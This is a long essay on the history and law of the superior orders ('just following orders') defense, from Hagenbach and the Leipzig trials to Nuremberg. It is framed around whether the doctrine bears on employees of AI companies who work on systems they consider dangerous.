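# The superior orders defense, from war crimes trials to employees of AI companies

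## What the plea of superior orders claims

The superior orders plea is the claim that a person accused of a crime is not guilty, or deserves a lighter punishment, because a superior ordered the act. Soldiers, police officers and officials have raised it for centuries, mostly in trials for war crimes. Many people know it as the Nuremberg defense, after the trials of Nazi leaders that began in 1945, or as "just following orders." Judges and treaty drafters now largely reject it as a full defense but still let it lower a sentence.

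Civilian employees make similar claims. An accountant who falsifies the books may say that a manager ordered it, and an engineer who helps build an AI system she believes is dangerous may say that building it is her job. Whether the law made for soldiers is useful in such cases depends on distinctions that criminal lawyers draw carefully and most other people do not.

### What makes an act a crime

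A serious crime usually has two parts. The first is the act and its result, such as firing a gun and killing someone. The second is the mental element, meaning what the person must have intended, known or consciously risked for the act to be a crime. A hunter who shoots and kills a hiker he honestly mistook for a deer is not a murderer, because he lacked the mental element for murder, though he may be guilty of a lesser crime of carelessness.

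Legal systems differ in what the prosecution must prove about the accused's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events." Awareness that it might occur is not enough. For at least some crimes, many national codes require only recklessness (running a risk one knows about) or negligence (missing a risk that a careful person would have noticed). The difference matters a good deal to people whose work adds to an uncertain danger.

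Even after the prosecution has proved the act and the mental element, the accused may argue justification, excuse or mitigation. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance Orders, Coercive Orders*, describes a justification as a rule that makes the conduct lawful because, in that case, the conduct protects something more important than what the law against it protects. Killing an attacker in self-defense is the usual example. With an excuse, the act is still wrong, but the person is not guilty because an ordinary, law-abiding but unheroic person would also have given way to the pressure or confusion. With mitigation, the conviction stands and the judge reduces the punishment.

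The choice between justification and excuse matters mainly for the other people involved. Vallini points out that if an order justified an unlawful killing, the victim would have no right to fight back, since nobody may use self-defense against a lawful act. The officer who gave the order would be hard to punish for requesting a lawful act, and the victim's family could not claim compensation. An excuse covers only the person who obeyed and does not change anyone else's rights or liability.

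Some lawyers have nevertheless thought that orders could justify an offense. The Italian criminal code once rested on the theory that military discipline could outweigh the offense, and some German scholars still accept a version of this for minor offenses. Vallini considers the idea untenable for international crimes. Ceccaroni's *Guilty of Obedience* likewise treats the order as an excuse at most. The remaining dispute is whether an order can ever excuse the person who obeyed it or can only mitigate the punishment.

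### Three rules for an ordered crime

In a hypothetical wartime case, a warship sinks an enemy transport, and a few survivors climb into a lifeboat. They are unarmed, and some are wounded. The captain orders a sailor at the machine gun to fire on them. The sailor can see who is in the boat, nobody threatens him, and naval law requires him to obey his captain. He fires and kills three people.

Under the most lenient rule, the sailor goes free and only the captain is guilty, even though the sailor knew he was shooting helpless people. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the superior answer." Lassa Oppenheim, who wrote a standard treatise on international law, stated it in 1906 for members of armed forces whose commanders order violations: "the members may not be punished, for the commanders are alone responsible."

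Charles Garraway, who served on the British delegation that negotiated the Rome Statute, explains the thinking behind the rule in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). Soldiers then counted as their commanders' tools, so blaming one for following an order would have seemed as absurd as blaming the gun. Vallini suggests that the rule amounts to a presumption, which no evidence can rebut, that the subordinate either made a forgivable mistake about the law or could not realistically have disobeyed. Neither is true of this sailor. Vallini adds that this unlimited form of the rule never had a firm basis in national law and that scholars immediately criticized it heavily.

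The Latin phrase "respondeat superior" has another, almost opposite use in company law, where it means that an employer is liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work. The doctrine does not shield the staff. If a delivery driver on his rounds knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist can sue both the company and the driver. American prosecutors use the same doctrine to charge companies with crimes committed by employees, and the employees can still be prosecuted too.

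Under the absolute liability approach, an order never excuses a crime and can at most mitigate the punishment. The sailor is guilty along with his captain, though the judges may choose to shorten his sentence because of the order. The Allies wrote this rule into the Nuremberg Charter in 1945, and the statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals repeated it in the 1990s. The name is somewhat misleading, because the prosecution must still prove the mental element and the accused can still plead something other than the order, such as a threat to his life.

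Under the conditional liability approach, an order excuses a subordinate unless he knew it was unlawful or it was manifestly unlawful. An order is manifestly unlawful if any ordinary person in the subordinate's place would see that it was unlawful. This second exception prevents a subordinate from escaping liability by claiming that he never thought about the law.

The sailor is guilty under this rule too, because an order to fire on a lifeboat is about as clearly illegal as an order can be. German judges considered a real order of this kind after the hospital ship *Llandovery Castle* was sunk in 1918. In a passage that Garraway quotes for the Lieber Institute, they found that killing people in the boats could be "nothing else but a breach of the law." The Pentagon's lawyers similarly write in their law of war manual that orders to fire on the shipwrecked "would be clearly illegal," according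 to Briefly's *A US strike on a suspected drug boat*.

A different order pulls the absolute and conditional approaches apart. The next morning the captain tells the same sailor to sink an empty fishing boat that belongs to an enemy village, and admits that the boat has no military value. The law of war allows forces to destroy enemy property only when military necessity demands it. The sailor has never heard of that limit and honestly believes that anything belonging to the enemy is a fair target. Ceccaroni counts the destruction of enemy property among the war crimes that a subordinate may fail to recognize, partly because judging military necessity is a commander's task. Under the absolute liability approach a court would have to convict, perhaps with a light sentence. Under the conditional one it could acquit, if the judges believed the sailor and thought that an ordinary person in his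 place might have made the same mistake. (Oppenheim's rule frees him again, as it always does.)

It is unclear how often the two approaches give different results in practice. According to Vallini, the legal scholar Paola Gaeta associates the absolute approach with international law and the conditional one with national courts. Vallini thinks such classifications obscure the single idea that has applied all along, which is that obedience could, in exceptional cases, excuse a subordinate under strict discipline who did not realize the act was criminal, provided the crime was not manifest. Garraway doubts that any case decided under the strict Nuremberg wording would have come out differently under the conditional wording in Article 33 of the Rome Statute.

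This seems right for massacres, and massacres and comparable atrocities dominate the famous trials. It is less convincing for orders like the one about the fishing boat, which contain nothing that would obviously alarm the person receiving them. Instructions at work are more often of this kind.

### Threats and mistakes

Defendants rarely plead superior orders alone. Wharton notes in *Defences to Criminal Liability* that defendants in the trials after the Second World War commonly combined the plea with duress and military necessity. This makes it easy to attribute an excuse to the order when it actually comes from another defense.

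Duress is a defense based on a threat of death or serious injury that the defendant had no reasonable way to escape. Wharton uses the word for threats that come from another person. If the captain holds a pistol to the sailor's head and tells him to fire or die, the sailor can plead duress. He could plead it equally well if a shipmate with no authority over him held the pistol, so the defense does not depend on the order.

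The International Criminal Court accepts duress as a defense only if the threat is of imminent death, or of imminent or continuing serious bodily harm. The person must also act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and must not intend a greater harm than the one he is trying to escape. Dismissal from a job falls far short of such a threat. According to Vallini, so does the ordinary and proportionate punishment that military law provides for disobedience. Even a threat of death may not be enough when the crime is killing innocent people. The appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal voted three to two against allowing duress as a full defense in such cases.

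In necessity, the pressure comes from circumstances. According to Wharton, judges at the same tribunal accepted that the defense could apply to stealing cattle in a besieged town where people were starving. Lawyers sometimes treat necessity as a justification, because the accused chose the lesser evil, and sometimes as an excuse, because the pressure was too great to resist. The word is also used more loosely, which can mislead. German industrialists tried after the war for using forced labor argued that the Nazi state would have made them suffer for refusing. Their tribunals called this "necessity," although the threat came from people and the defense looks in substance like duress.

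A mistake of fact works differently, because it removes the mental element of the crime. Suppose the lifeboat lies in fog and the captain says it holds armed commandos about to attack. The sailor believes him and fires. He did not intend to kill shipwrecked people, so he has not committed that crime and needs no excuse. Vallini's example is a pilot who bombs what his commander has described as a weapons depot, but only civilians live there and the pilot cannot see this. Even a careless pilot would escape conviction for an international crime, since negligence is not enough to convict a subordinate. Vallini thinks a pilot who suspected the truth and accepted the risk could be liable under general international criminal law, though not under the Rome Statute.

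In a mistake of law, the person has the facts right. The sailor sees who is in the boat but thinks the law of war lets him kill enemy troops whatever their condition. Courts are far less forgiving of this than of a mistake of fact, on the old principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. The International Criminal Court's statute keeps that principle but makes exceptions for a mistake of law that removes the mental element of the crime and for one that meets the conditions of Article 33 on superior orders.

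This exception shows fairly well what is left of the plea once other defenses cover threats and factual errors. The defendant knew what he was doing and took the order as a sign that it was allowed. Vallini adds the trained habit of obeying at once, before any question about legality comes up. In this account, an order guides the subordinate by presenting the act as right and coerces him by triggering the habit. Vallini concedes that a court will find it very hard to tell whether a particular defendant obeyed from habit or from fear of punishment, which he may not know himself.

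### Carrying out a crime and helping with it

The sailor at the gun is a principal, the person who carries out the crime. A crewman who brings up ammunition so that the sailor can fire on the lifeboat is an accessory, someone who helps another person commit a crime without carrying it out. The International Criminal Court can convict people who commit a crime, order it, or assist in it, including by "providing the means for its commission." The captain is therefore liable for his order even if the sailor has an excuse.

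Company employees are usually in the crewman's position. Their firms make, sell, ship or finance things that someone else, often a customer or a government, uses to commit the crime. The employees' work can look ordinary. Vallini imagines a subordinate who has a lawful order to take weapons to a certain place and leaves them there for mercenaries, who then massacre civilians. Moving weapons was part of the job, and only the link to the mercenaries' crime makes it criminal. A case against an employee therefore tends to depend on what the employee knew about the customer's plans or wanted to happen. Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires that the helper act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, while some other courts have required only knowledge.

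Accessories may also be less able to plead superior orders. In its 2024 judgment on Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic police in Timbuktu, a trial chamber of the International Criminal Court read Article 33 as covering people who commit a crime under orders but not people who only assist in one. Vallini finds this paradoxical, because a man who fires on orders could use the plea but a man who fetches the ammunition on orders could not. The judges may have had in mind orders that are lawful in themselves, such as an order to move weapons. But if other chambers follow the literal reading, an employee accused of assisting a crime could not use Article 33.

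All of this law developed around soldiers, who have a legal duty to obey and little time or means to check what their superiors tell them. An engineer at an AI company has a contract and can usually resign. Some of the reasons for leniency toward soldiers may also hold for employees, even if others do not. The three rules also apply only where there is a crime. If firing on lifeboats were legal, the sailor would need no plea. Most work on risky AI breaks no existing law, even where the people doing it think it may contribute to serious harm. What responsibility do they bear, and to whom, when the work their employer assigns is legal?

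## From obedience as a full excuse to the Leipzig trials, 1474 to 1944

Histories of the superior orders plea usually begin at Breisach, a town on the upper Rhine, in 1474. Peter von Hagenbach had governed the surrounding lands for five years on behalf of Charles the Bold, Duke of Burgundy. After a revolt ended Burgundian rule, 28 judges from towns across the region tried him for murder, rape and other crimes. His advocate argued that soldiers owe absolute obedience and that Hagenbach had no right to question the duke's orders. According to Lyons, in *Microhistories #16*, he also asked to call Charles as a witness. The judges refused, reasoning that Hagenbach should have known his actions were illegal whatever the duke had ordered. They stripped him of his knighthood and sentenced him to death.

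The case became famous because of the Nuremberg trials. Gordon, in *The Trial of Peter von Hagenbach*, traces its legal reputation to Georg Schwarzenberger, a jurist who had fled Nazi persecution. Schwarzenberger presented it as a forerunner of Nuremberg in the *Manchester Guardian* in September 1946, while the Nuremberg judges were still deliberating, and American prosecutors cited it in later trials. Revisionist historians see it as a show trial aimed at Charles's territorial ambitions and based on confessions obtained by torture. They add that every judge was a subject of the Holy Roman Empire and that no war was under way, so the trial was neither international nor a war crimes trial. Gordon replies that Burgundy's hold on the territory was arguably a hostile occupation and that the empire had by then stopped working as a political unit.

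Even if Gordon is right, the case is a weak precedent for ordinary subordinates. Hagenbach was a governor with soldiers under him, and the judges convicted him of crimes that he had a duty to prevent, as Takemura (2015) notes in *The History of the Defence of Superior Orders*. But there is other early evidence against the plea. Maogoto's *The Superior Orders Defence* cites the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who wrote in 1625 that nobody should carry out an order contrary to natural law or God's commandments. In 1660 an English court rejected the plea of Daniel Axtell, who had commanded the guard at the trial and execution of Charles I, and he was executed. The idea that obedience is a full excuse was therefore disputed long before modern lawyers rejected it.

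### Why only the commander answered

Lassa Oppenheim's 1906 rule, under which only the commander was responsible, fitted the international law of his day, which bound states and had few rules for individuals. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, for example, made a government liable to compensate for its army's violations but contained almost nothing on punishing the soldiers. Under the act of state doctrine, a soldier who carried out his government's policy was acting as the state, and the injured country's complaint was against the state. Satō (2011), in *The Execution of Illegal Orders and International Criminal Responsibility*, describes the individual's responsibility as absorbed into the state's.

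Officers also worried about discipline. Sir Graham Bower, a former British naval commander, told the Grotius Society in London in 1915 that German submarine attacks on merchant ships were cruel and inhumane. But he blamed the commanders' superiors, because he thought punishing men for obeying would undermine every army and navy in the world.

The military manuals matched Oppenheim's view, but they were hardly independent support for it, since he wrote the British handbook of 1912. Under the handbook, soldiers who broke the laws of war on the orders of their government or commander were not war criminals, and the enemy could not punish them. The American army adopted the same rule in 1914, adding that the enemy could punish the commanders who gave such orders if it captured them. Maogoto points out that a commander whom the enemy never caught, or whose side won, might escape punishment. A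 commander who was himself following government orders had the same excuse as his men. That left the head of state, who was protected by sovereign immunity.

Germany and Austria-Hungary had stricter rules. Like Oppenheim, Section 47 of the German Military Penal Code of 1872 generally held the superior alone responsible for a crime committed on his orders. But it made the subordinate punishable as an accomplice if he went beyond the order, or if he knew that the order concerned an act aimed at a crime. In 1915 an Austro-Hungarian military court adopted a different test, under which the subordinate was liable for acts that "clearly and manifestly" conflicted with criminal law and the customs of war. This test depended on the order itself and not only on what the subordinate knew.

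### The trials at Leipzig

The Treaty of Versailles gave the Allies the right to try Germans for war crimes, and in February 1920 they handed over a list of 896 suspects. The German government replied that arresting many of them would bring the government down, and offered to hold trials before its own supreme court, the Reichsgericht, in Leipzig. The Allies agreed to test the offer with 45 cases. The judges applied German criminal law, including section 47, and looked to international law to decide which acts of war were lawful.

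Neuner (2014), in *When Justice Is Left to the Losers*, counts 12 Leipzig trials of 17 men between January 1921 and July 1922. Ten were convicted, and none received more than five years. The Allied press and governments mostly regarded the trials as a farce, but the trials produced what Neuner calls the first significant body of case law on superior orders.

The court first accepted the plea in a minor incident. On 1 April 1917, British prisoners refused to work at a camp where Robert Neumann was a guard. His sergeant tried persuasion, telephoned the camp commandant for instructions and then ordered the guards to "set about" the prisoners. Neumann punched and kicked a Scottish prisoner named Florence. The judges held that the order covered this assault. They saw no reason for him to doubt that the order was legal, since a commander may use force to restore discipline, and nobody had proved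 that the guards used more force than they needed. They convicted him of a dozen other assaults that nobody had ordered and sentenced him to six months in prison.

Two days later, on 4 June 1921, the same judges tried Karl Neumann, a submarine commander who admitted torpedoing the British hospital ship *Dover Castle*. The laws of war protected hospital ships, but the German government had declared in 1917 that its enemies were using them for military purposes, and the German Admiralty had ordered attacks on them. The trial took only a few hours, according to a *Manchester Guardian* correspondent's account in Papers Past's *U-Boat Commander*.

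The judges acquitted Neumann. They reasoned that he had a duty to obey the Admiralty, his highest service authority, and that under section 47 only his superiors were responsible unless he knew they were ordering a crime. He had read the government's memoranda about hospital ships and believed them, partly because comrades had told him similar things. He therefore took the attacks for lawful reprisals, otherwise illegal acts that a country may use to make its enemy stop breaking the law.

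This reasoning did not require the judges to decide whether the sinking was lawful. In the House of Commons an MP asked whether they had acquitted Neumann partly because such attacks were justified on ships carrying soldiers wounded on land. Hansard (1921), the record of British parliamentary debates, records that the Solicitor General, Sir Ernest Pollock, answered no. The president of the court reportedly went further than the reasoning required. According to a press report in Papers Past, the New Zealand newspaper archive, he said that Neumann's orders were undoubtedly justified and that all civilised nations recognised that a superior's orders cover a subordinate. Seventeen days later the British Attorney General, Sir Gordon Hewart, told the Commons that English law did not recognise the German rule, as Hansard records.

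### The lifeboats of the *Llandovery Castle*

The German authorities acted on their own initiative in arresting Dithmar and Boldt, the two officers convicted over the *Llandovery Castle*. Britain had asked for their commander, Helmut Patzig, who could not be found, but had not put the two officers on its list of accused. Claud Mullins attended the trial with the British mission and published long extracts from the judgment. The B&C Staff Register, a website on the shipping line that owned the vessel, reprints them.

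On the evening of 27 June 1918 Patzig's submarine, U-86, torpedoed the hospital ship about 116 miles southwest of Ireland. The ship carried 258 people, all crew or Canadian medical staff. German orders allowed attacks on hospital ships only inside a certain zone, and Patzig knew he was far outside it. He suspected the ship was carrying American airmen, and he fired against the advice of Ludwig Dithmar, his first officer of the watch. After the ship sank, he questioned survivors in one of the lifeboats and found no evidence of airmen or munitions.

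Patzig then sent the rest of the crew below and stayed on deck with Dithmar, second officer John Boldt and a gunner. The submarine's gun fired at the lifeboats, and the judges found that it destroyed two of the three that had escaped the sinking. (Later writers often mention machine guns, but the judgment describes shells.) Twenty-four people survived. Patzig left the shooting out of his log, drew a false course on the chart and made his crew promise to keep silent.

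The judges classed the killing as manslaughter rather than murder because Patzig might have acted in a moment of excitement. They treated Dithmar and Boldt as accessories because the two men had supported him, but nobody had proved that they shared his intention.

The judges accepted in substance that a subordinate is ordinarily "under no obligation to question the order of his superior officer" and may assume that it is legal. He can no longer do so if the order is against the law beyond any doubt and this is "universally known to everybody, including also the accused." The judges stressed that such cases are rare, but they thought this was one. Dithmar and Boldt were professional naval officers and knew that they had no right to kill defenseless people. They had also learned from the questioning of the survivors who was in the boats. They must have realized that Patzig wanted to use them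 to break the law, and they should have refused.

The judges added that a refusal would have worked, because Patzig wanted to hide the torpedoing and could not do so without his officers' cooperation, and that both officers knew this. A naval expert had disputed in court that the two could have refused to obey Patzig.

The order did affect the sentence. The judges said that the main guilt was Patzig's, that refusing a commander on a submarine would have taken "a specially high degree of resolution," and that the two men could not shake off their habit of obedience. They counted this as mitigation, though it did not make the men innocent. Against that mitigation, they weighed how gravely the killing violated ethics and the shame it had brought on the German fleet, and they gave each man four years. The prosecutor had asked for four years of hard labor, but the court did not impose the hard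 labor, according to The New York Times' *4 Years for Sinking a Hospital Ship* (1921).

Dithmar's reluctance did not help him. He had advised against the torpedoing, and Mullins believed he was the officer who quietly told survivors to get away. But he stayed on deck while the gun fired, and at the trial both men refused to explain themselves because of their promise to Patzig. Mullins thought Dithmar could have reduced his share of the blame by giving evidence.

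The two submarine cases are consistent if the test is what the accused knew. Karl Neumann's government had given him a legal argument and apparent facts to support it. Dithmar and Boldt had no such argument, and the facts they had gathered themselves contradicted Patzig's suspicions. This test makes the German rule lenient toward anyone whose superiors supply a plausible justification, even a false one, which gives superiors who plan a crime a strong reason to supply one.

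It is less clear what "universally known" added to section 47, which required actual knowledge. Neuner, following the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, reads it as a way of proving knowledge, since a court can infer that the accused knew an act was illegal if everybody knows it. The judges had gone further ten days earlier, when they sentenced Major Benno Crusius. Crusius said that his general had ordered the killing of wounded French prisoners in August 1914. The judges found that no such order had been given and that Crusius had not realized that one would be illegal. They still convicted him, because with proper care he would have seen what was obvious to many of his own men. But they convicted him only of negligent manslaughter and sentenced him to two years.

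Dithmar and Boldt, the two men convicted in the *Llandovery Castle* case, both escaped from custody. In 1928 another panel of the same court, in closed session, quashed the judgment and acquitted them, and they received compensation for their time in detention. The court ended Patzig's case in 1931 under an amnesty law, and from 1940 he commanded a submarine again. The court's 1921 reasoning had more influence abroad than in Germany.

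### Lauterpacht and the manuals of 1944

British lawyers had begun to doubt Oppenheim's rule before the Leipzig trials. In 1918 a government committee recommended that courts trying German war criminals reject the plea for acts "flagrantly" and "obviously" contrary to the laws of war, but the manual did not change.

The change came in the 1940 sixth edition of Oppenheim's own book, edited years after his death by Hersch Lauterpacht, who held Oppenheim's former chair at Cambridge. Lauterpacht wrote that an order does not stop an act from being a war crime and does not, in principle, protect the person who carried it out. Soldiers had to obey only lawful orders, he wrote, and could not escape liability for acts that "both violate unchallenged rules of warfare and outrage the general sentiment of humanity." He also objected that blaming only the person who gave the order could shift all responsibility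 to a head of state whom courts might be unable to try.

Other scholars defended the older view. Clyde Eagleton, an American expert on international law, argued in 1943 that most people would find it repugnant to punish soldiers who seldom knew whether an order was legal and risked immediate execution for refusing it. Hans Kelsen argued the same year that armies depend on unconditional obedience and that responsibility therefore belongs with the superiors. Sheldon Glueck of Harvard replied in 1944 that the rule in the manuals would make it impossible to convict many Nazi war criminals.

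Britain revised its manual in the spring of 1944, copying Lauterpacht's language almost word for word, and the United States followed on 15 November. Neither revision went as far as absolute liability. The British text covered only unchallenged rules and outrageous acts. Under the American text, soldiers who broke the laws of war could be punished, but an order "may be taken into consideration in determining culpability," and a court could consider it when deciding guilt as well as punishment.

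The timing left the Allies open to the charge that they had changed the rule to suit the trials they were planning. Maogoto largely accepts this, and thinks the change was "no doubt driven by pragmatism" because the plea was clearly going to be the main defense. Nearly everything the defendants would be accused of had also happened while the old manuals were in force. When a British court tried the crew of a German submarine for killing survivors of the steamer *Peleus*, a German defense lawyer appealed to "the good old English principles" on obedience, according to the trial report reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

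One reply is that the manuals of 1912 and 1914 had never been law, and that they had misstated the law until the revisions corrected them. An American tribunal at Nuremberg held in 1948 that army regulations are "not a competent source of International Law," in a judgment that the ICRC also reproduces. Hewart's 1921 statement supports this reply for English law, and Glueck cited nineteenth-century American cases in which courts had rejected the plea of subordinates who knew, or had reason to know, that an order was illegal. But a soldier could hardly be expected to know that his enemy's official handbook was wrong.

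A better reply is that Germany's Section 47 remained in force throughout the Second World War, so a German soldier who knew that he was carrying out a crime had no full excuse in his own country's courts either. The trial record published by the Mazal Library shows that American judges cited the *Llandovery Castle* judgment as German precedent on superior orders when they tried the leaders of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile killing squads of the SS.

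The Allies probably acted when they did because trials were coming, but the rule was not new for defendants who knew their orders were criminal. This reply is weaker for a soldier who honestly believed his orders were lawful, as Karl Neumann did. Section 47 would have protected him, but under Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, which the Allies adopted in August 1945, a defendant's orders could only reduce his punishment.

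## Nuremberg and the moral choice test, 1945 to 1950

The Allies adopted Article 8 after more than a year of argument about what, if anything, should excuse a subordinate. Much of the argument took place in the London-based United Nations War Crimes Commission, which Allied governments had founded in October 1943 to collect evidence and advise on trials. The commission's official history (1948) reprints two rival drafts from 1944.

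Under the majority's draft, an order was no defense if it so clearly violated the laws of war that a person of ordinary understanding, of the accused's rank and in his situation, should have known it was illegal. The Czechoslovak representative objected that this would treat members of the SS and the Gestapo (the Nazi secret police) more leniently than some Allied countries' laws did. Under his alternative, an order was never a defense in itself, but a court could acquit the accused or reduce his punishment if he had acted under irresistible compulsion. Compulsion would not excuse him if the crime was revolting or if he belonged to an organization whose members could expect to carry out criminal orders.

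The majority was concerned with what a subordinate could have known, while the Czechoslovak representative was concerned with the consequences the subordinate would have faced for refusing. Lauterpacht thought both mattered. In a memorandum for another group of Allied lawyers, he proposed that a soldier could rely fully on an order as a defense if it was not unlawful on its face and disobedience would have exposed him to the full rigors of military discipline. A soldier who obeyed an obviously unlawful order when he could have refused without immediate danger would have no excuse. Lauterpacht expected many cases to fall between these two.

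In March 1945 the commission's members reported that they could not "usefully propound any principle or rule," partly because their countries' laws differed. The only point they agreed on unanimously was that obeying an order does not by itself relieve a person of responsibility for a war crime.

### The drafting of Article 8

The American draft treaty of April 1945 would have let the judges consider a superior order "either in defense or in mitigation of punishment." Robert Jackson, the Supreme Court justice who negotiated for the United States and then led its prosecution team, published the drafts and minutes in *Report of Robert H. Jackson United States Representative to the International Conference* (1949).

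The four powers discussed the plea of superior orders in London on 24 July 1945. General Iona Nikitchenko, the Soviet delegate and later a judge at Nuremberg, asked whether it was proper to speak of major criminals as carrying out a superior's orders. Garraway (1999), in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, uses this question to argue that the Allies designed the strict rule against the plea for leaders, and that it could be unjust to apply it to ordinary soldiers.

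The minutes support this only in part. Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, the British delegate, answered that the prisoners were already saying they had only done what Hitler told them. Nikitchenko then explained that he did not object to ruling out the defense, but to offering major criminals a lighter sentence because of their orders. He was therefore asking for a harsher rule, and he dropped the point when the others disagreed.

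The other delegates wanted to keep mitigation for less important people. Maxwell Fyfe suggested that the tribunal might spare the life of a man whom the Nazis had threatened to shoot if he disobeyed, provided he "wasn't too important." Jackson said the Americans had included the clause because they planned to have whole organizations declared criminal, which would reach thousands of members of the Gestapo and the SS. The delegates were therefore considering people well below the leadership, but they still offered them only a lighter sentence. Jackson summed up the original American proposal as "not an absolute defense but a mitigation." But the April draft had also let judges treat an order as a defense, and nobody at that session explained why that option should be dropped.

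Jackson did want to protect ordinary people in another way, by having the definition of the crimes concentrate on the people who had planned the war. Earlier the same day he had criticized a British draft because it would cover a private soldier "who had no choice but to go where he was ordered," and a farmer who had accepted some slave labor at harvest time.

Under the final text of Article 8 of the charter of the International Military Tribunal (1945), the fact that a defendant acted on orders "shall not free him from responsibility," but the judges could consider it in mitigation "if the Tribunal determines that justice so requires." Article 7 prevented heads of state and officials from using their position as a defense. Jackson, like Lauterpacht, worried that without these rules responsibility could pass up to a ruler whom no court could try. He had written in June 1945 that modern society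 could not tolerate "so broad an arch of official irresponsibility."

In December 1945 the four powers occupying Germany issued Control Council Law No. 10, which governed trials of less prominent suspects. Its rule on orders was nearly the same as the one written for the trial of two dozen leaders. An order did not free a person from responsibility for a crime, but judges could consider it in mitigation.

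Allied rules varied more than these two texts suggest. The United Nations War Crimes Commission also reprints Canadian regulations, issued three weeks after the London agreement, that let a court treat an order as a full defense. Norwegian judges could waive punishment entirely in especially extenuating circumstances. Poland allowed only a reduced sentence, even for a person who had acted under a threat. Under the charter for the Tokyo trial of Japanese leaders, an order was not "of itself" enough to free the accused. Takemura notes that this wording left the judges some room to consider orders as part of another defense, such as duress or a mistake of law.

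### The main judgment

The tribunal at Nuremberg delivered its judgment on 30 September and 1 October 1946. It sentenced twelve defendants to death and seven to prison, according to the United Nations' *Affirmation of the Principles of International Law*, and acquitted three. Most of the defendants had argued that they acted on Hitler's orders.

The judges dealt with the plea in one short paragraph, which PHDN, a French history website, reproduces. They wrote that Article 8 was "in conformity with the law of all nations." They said no legal system had ever accepted an order to kill or torture in violation of the laws of war as a defense, though an order could reduce the punishment. They added that the true test, which most countries' criminal law contained in varying degrees, was "whether moral choice was in fact possible."

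The claim about all nations was too strong. Eighteen months earlier, the War Crimes Commission had declined to state a rule because its members' laws differed. Lauterpacht had reported that French law apparently treated superior orders as a complete excuse for French soldiers, but not for enemy soldiers. Until 1944, the British and American manuals had protected soldiers who obeyed orders. The judges' claim is easier to defend if they meant only that few courts would excuse obvious brutality.

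The remark about moral choice is more puzzling, because Article 8 contains no such test. If the test decides guilt, a defendant who had no moral choice goes free partly because of an order, which Article 8 seems to forbid. If the test affects only the sentence, a court must convict a person who could not have acted otherwise, and it is hard to see why the judges would call this the "true test." The remark is consistent with Article 8 if the judges were thinking of duress, because Article 8 concerned only the order, and a defendant could still plead a threat to his life as a separate defense. But the judges did not mention duress in the passage or say how much pressure would remove a person's moral choice.

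The judges also did not apply the moral choice test to the two defendants who relied most heavily on their duty as soldiers. One was Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, who had headed the High Command of the German armed forces. The judges noted that he did not deny his connection with the crimes, according to the verdict reproduced on TracesOfWar, a website on the history of the war. He had directed that Soviet prisoners work in the German war industry, and had ordered French, Dutch and Belgian civilians to work on coastal fortifications. The judges ruled that Article 8 barred his defense of superior orders, and that the crimes were too shocking for those orders to count even in mitigation.

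General Alfred Jodl had been Keitel's chief of operations. According to a transcript held by Harvard Law School, his lawyer argued that a man in Jodl's post advised the supreme commander and carried out his decisions but did not give orders himself. The judges of the International Military Tribunal pointed to an order Jodl had signed in October 1941 to refuse any surrender by Leningrad or Moscow and destroy both cities. They wrote that no soldier had ever been required to take part in such crimes. They said Jodl could not hide behind "a mythical requirement of soldierly obedience at all costs," and the Allies hanged both him and Keitel.

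After the verdicts, some American officers feared that the tribunal had punished soldiers for doing their duty. Jackson responded in a speech at the National War College, published as *The Significance of the Nuremberg Trials to the Armed Forces* (1946). He argued that the Allies had hanged war criminals, not military men who were only following orders. His description fits the evidence against Keitel and Jodl, who had helped to turn Hitler's wishes into orders for others. So their cases offer little guidance about people further down the chain of command.

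### Three later trials of officers

American judges at Nuremberg considered the superior orders defense in a series of trials under Law No. 10. The defendants in the Hostages case were generals whose troops had executed thousands of civilians in southeastern Europe in reprisal for attacks by partisans. In a passage that Garraway quotes, the judges held in February 1948 that the law protects a subordinate who did not know an order was illegal and "could not reasonably have been expected to know." They reasoned that such a person lacks the wrongful intent that a crime requires.

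This let the judges avoid the prohibition in Law No. 10 without openly contradicting it. A defendant who lacked the required intent had committed no crime, so the judges did not have to treat the order as freeing him from responsibility. In substance, though, they had adopted the conditional liability approach, with a test that combined what the subordinate actually knew and how plainly illegal the order was.

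The judges' reasoning stretches the usual meaning of intent. A soldier who shoots a hostage on purpose intends to kill, whatever he believes about the law, and courts do not normally treat ignorance of the law as a lack of intent. In effect, the judges made an exception for reasonable mistakes of law by people under orders. The exception made some sense in a case about hostages, because the same judges accepted that an army could lawfully execute hostages under strict conditions, and states did not clearly prohibit taking civilian hostages until the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

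The superior orders defense did not help Field Marshal Wilhelm List, the most senior defendant. He had passed on an order from Keitel to execute between 50 and 100 people for each German soldier killed. The judges thought a field marshal with more than forty years' experience knew, or ought to have known, that this was criminal. They sentenced him to life in prison.

Nearly all the defendants in the Einsatzgruppen case, which ended in April 1948, were SS officers from the squads that had shot Jews and others across the occupied Soviet Union. They could hardly claim ignorance of the law plausibly, and the judges concentrated on compulsion. According to the trial record published by the Mazal Library, the judges first rejected the idea that a soldier must obey every order like "a piece of machinery." If he had to, they reasoned, a sergeant could order a corporal to shoot their lieutenant, the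 lieutenant could have his captain killed in the same way, and none of the men who fired would be to blame.

The judges still accepted that no law requires an innocent person to give up his life, or suffer serious harm, to avoid committing a crime he condemns. But the threat had to be "imminent, real, and inevitable," and the person had to be acting against his own will, so someone who agreed with the purpose of the order could not claim that it had coerced him. A person who had knowingly joined an illegal program also could not plead that he was forced into a foreseeable next step.

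The condition about agreement makes sense as a check that the threat caused the crime, since an officer who would have killed willingly did not kill because of a threat. It is harder to defend when the threat is real, because a man with a pistol at his head may have no choice even if he shares his superior's beliefs. The judges did not need to resolve this, because they found no evidence that any defendant had faced such a threat. Otto Ohlendorf, who had commanded one of the squads, testified that he had excused some men who disagreed with the killings and sent some of them back to Germany. The judges sentenced him and thirteen others to death.

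They accepted in principle that duress could fully excuse killing innocent people, a view that a majority of the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges rejected in the 1990s.

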